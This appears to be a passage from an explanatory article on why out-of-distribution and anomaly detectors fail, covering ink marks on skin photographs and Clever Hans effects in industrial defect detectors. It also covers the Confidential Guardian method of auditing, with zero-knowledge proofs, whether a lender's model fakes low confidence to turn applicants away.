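Suppose two independent features have variances of 100 and 1, and a clean photograph lies exactly at the class mean. A mark that shifts the photograph by 5 along the first feature adds 5²/100 = 0.25 to the squared distance, while a mark that shifts it by 5 along the second adds 5²/1 = 25. Familiar photographs have an average squared distance of 1 along each feature, so the first shift is within ordinary variation. With a threshold of 12, the system would reject only the photograph with the second mark, even though both marks are equally new and cause shifts of the same size.

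If black ink caused the first shift, a faithful heat map would give it almost no weight, and erasing the ink would hardly change the score. A doctor could then wrongly conclude that the classifier had been trained on photographs with black ink. This mistake could matter because the classifiers' accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on photographs with black ink than on familiar ones, and 20 points lower on those with purple ink.

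Anthony and colleagues tested the proposed cause by splitting the features of one network layer into independent directions. For each direction, they measured how much familiar images varied along it and how well it separated similar from dissimilar colours. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.47, which supports the proposed cause, but colour clearly affected low-variance directions too.

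The effect also depends on which layer supplies the features. In some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues report the layer that worked best for each type of mark. A clinic can't choose a layer this way, because it doesn't know which marks will appear.

### Two attempted remedies

The first remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images at random. Slight variation raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.856 for red ink and from 0.636 to 0.709 for the other colours, but the gap between them didn't shrink. Stronger variation narrowed the gap only slightly and lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 percentage points. For some other detectors, the variation made red ink harder to detect.

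The second remedy removes the feature directions that respond most to colour. Anthony and colleagues used the charts to find the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, removed them, and tested the detector on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for dissimilar ink and stayed about the same for red ink, at 0.775.

Removing a direction can't increase an inked photograph's distance, but it can help by removing ordinary variation that hides the ink's effect on other directions. Removing too many directions also removes useful information. With ten removed, AUROC fell to 0.594 for dissimilar ink and 0.537 for red ink, and with twenty removed, both were slightly below chance. Another detector did worse on all colours with five directions removed.

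This remedy worked on ink as well as on charts, but it requires examples of unfamiliar marks in several colours. So if developers haven't thought of a kind of novelty, such as an unusual texture, they can't find the directions that hide it.

One method, which reconstructs images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), showed no drop for dissimilar colours in any test on skin photographs. It took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

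### Backgrounds that outweigh the object

Density-based detectors estimate how probable an image is and reject improbable ones. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such detectors assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This can happen when the background dominates an image's simple statistics, such as how smoothly neighbouring pixels vary.

Suppose a detector adds up the log-probabilities of 100 patches, where values closer to zero are more probable. A familiar photograph has 90 patches of skin and 10 of lesion, each with a log-probability of −2, for a total of −200. An unfamiliar photograph has 90 patches of very smooth background at −1.5 each and 10 patches of a strange object at −6 each. Its total is −135 − 60 = −195, so the detector rates it as more familiar. A faithful explanation would attribute this rating to the smooth background,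 but a doctor could not learn from it whether the object is new.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A detector can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for it in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag unusual ones. Factories use them to find defective products.

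The experiment tested three detectors on images in which people had marked the defects. A density-based detector compared each image with the training images, an autoencoder reconstructed it, and a one-class network measured how far the image's features were from the centre of the normal ones. Cosine similarity measured how closely heat maps of each detector's anomaly score matched the marked defects. For each detector, the table shows the product with the largest difference between AUROC and this similarity.

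| Detector | Product | AUROC | Match between heat map and defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-based | Wood | 0.947 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.950 | 0.26 |
| One-class network | Toothbrush | 0.964 | 0.20 |

All three detectors had high AUROCs, but these scores didn't show that, on a piece of wood with small holes, the density-based detector responded mostly to the grain. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a detector responded more to the grain than to a liquid stain.

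Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors to the design of the detectors. In images with many pixels, the distances between any two images tend to be similar. The density-based score then becomes roughly

‖x − x̄‖² + a constant,

where x̄ is the average of the normal images. Averaging blurs the grain, which runs differently in every piece of wood, so even normal grain differs from the average. The autoencoder failed for a different reason. It reproduced a large piece of dirt in the centre of a bottle more easily than the fine, normal details near the edge, so most of the error was at the edge. More training images would not necessarily solve either problem.

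A detector can also flag an image because of a quirk in its training data. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector trained to treat horses as anomalies. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark in the lower left corner, and in some of them the detector gave the watermark a high anomaly score and the rest of the picture a low one.

A low match between a heat map and a defect doesn't always mean that the detector used the wrong pixels. A heat map that gives equal weight to a quarter of the defect's pixels and none to any others has a match of only 0.5, even though every highlighted pixel belongs to the defect. A stronger test is to change the suspected cause, as in the smudge experiment.

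### Better pictures, worse detection

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, ran such a test on a simple detector that scores each image by its pixel-by-pixel difference from the nearest normal images. On five kinds of product, its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from irrelevant background pixels. They traced this part mainly to very fine detail, including noise.

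They then shrank the images with different software, which smooths out fine detail. People would consider the new images slightly better, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The table shows the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most defects and raises few false alarms. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares the features of small patches.

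| Detector | Original images | Smoother images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pixel distance, with blurring | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore, with blurring | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Blurring every image before scoring it repaired both detectors almost completely, which is good evidence that fine detail was the cause.

Suppose a detector rejects images with a score above 10. A scratch adds 6 and noise adds 5, so the image scores 11 and the detector rejects it. A heat map would correctly show the scratch as the largest contribution, and an inspector would have no reason to doubt it. But in a smoother image, the noise adds only 1, so the score falls to 7 and the same scratch passes. If a new camera added more noise, the detector might reject products with no defect.

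Kauffmann and colleagues also found the effect in the features of large general-purpose networks. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, produced similar features for X-rays of patients with COVID-19 partly because the X-rays had similar text printed on them. A classifier built on these features was 88.6% accurate overall, but on the more varied of two image collections it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of patients without the disease. A nearest-neighbour detector built on the same features could accept an unfamiliar X-ray because of its lettering. It would display the neighbours that determined its score, but a doctor would probably assume that the X-rays were similar because of the lungs.

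### Uncertainty created on purpose

An operator could also make a model report low confidence about people it wants to turn away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review instead of openly refusing them. The lender could truthfully say that the model's confidence was below the threshold. An explanation of the score could also be faithful, since the model would compute the low score from the applicant's details. But the score would be low because the lender wanted it to be, not because the case was difficult.

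Auditors can look for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if it is right about 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. If it is right 95% of the time at that confidence, it is less certain than it should be. Rabanser and colleagues sort a set of reference cases into M ranges of confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

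where B_m is the set of cases in range m, N is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that range.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 in 950 of 1,000 reference cases and 0.55 in the other 50, and it is right 95% of the time in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy in the second group is 0.40, but the expected calibration error is only 0.05 · 0.40 = 0.02. The average error can be small even when a few people are affected by a large gap, so the audit checks each confidence range separately.

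A company might not want to show an auditor its model, and an auditor can't simply trust the confidence values that the company reports. *Confidential Guardian* addresses both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The company makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the company from replacing it during the audit.
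2. It proves that the probabilities for each reference case came from this model.
3. It proves that it sorted the cases by confidence and added up the results correctly.
4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every range is below an agreed limit.

This prevents the company from inventing confidence values for the audit. To show that the audited model is also the one in use, the company would have to link its decisions about real applicants to the same commitment.

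Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on models whose confidence they had deliberately lowered for part of the data. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the lowered confidence. The table shows the calibration errors and the time needed to prove the results for one reference case.

| Data | Average error, original model | Average error, altered model | Gap in the affected range | Seconds per case |
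|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.033 |
| Small photographs | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | up to 333 |
| Faces | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 |
| Loans | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 |
| Incomes | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 |

In every test, the gap in the affected range was much larger than the average error. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a possible tolerance for the average error. With a tolerance of 0.03, the altered models for loans and incomes would both have passed an audit based on the average.

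Proving the results is manageable for tables of data but not yet for large image models. At these speeds, all 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour on a laptop. The 4,741 faces would take about 18 days and require exchanging about 6 terabytes of data. The times for photographs and faces are estimates. An auditor could use fewer cases or spread the work over several computers.

### What the reference data can miss

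The audit can only find false uncertainty about people like those in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected cases from that data, the gap became harder to detect. With all of them removed, the model still looked slightly too uncertain, probably because its confidence had also fallen for similar cases.

Even if the reference data include the affected people, other cases can hide the model's underconfidence about them. Suppose 20 affected cases and 180 difficult ones all have a confidence of 0.55. If the model is right on 19 of the affected cases and 99 of the difficult ones, its overall accuracy is 59%. The gap between accuracy and confidence is only 0.04, compared with 0.40 for the affected cases alone. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking groups separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using several reference sets that cover different groups and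 periods.

If the auditor supplies the data, the company can't choose easy cases, but collecting suitable data may be expensive. If the company supplies it, the audit is cheaper but depends on the company to choose representative cases. Rabanser and colleagues consider the second arrangement more suitable for quality checks where there is less reason to suspect cheating.

A model can fail an audit without anyone having acted dishonestly, because models are often poorly calibrated for rare classes or where training data are sparse, and calibration can worsen as the population changes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. They suggest a stricter tolerance for medical diagnosis than for product recommendations.

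The audit applies to abstentions based on class probabilities, because an auditor can compare a probability with how often the model is right. A Mahalanobis distance of 12 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so an auditor can't use this check to tell whether the distance is too high. If a company says it rejected someone's case because the case was unlike the training data, an auditor would have to compare the case with that data, which the protocol keeps secret.
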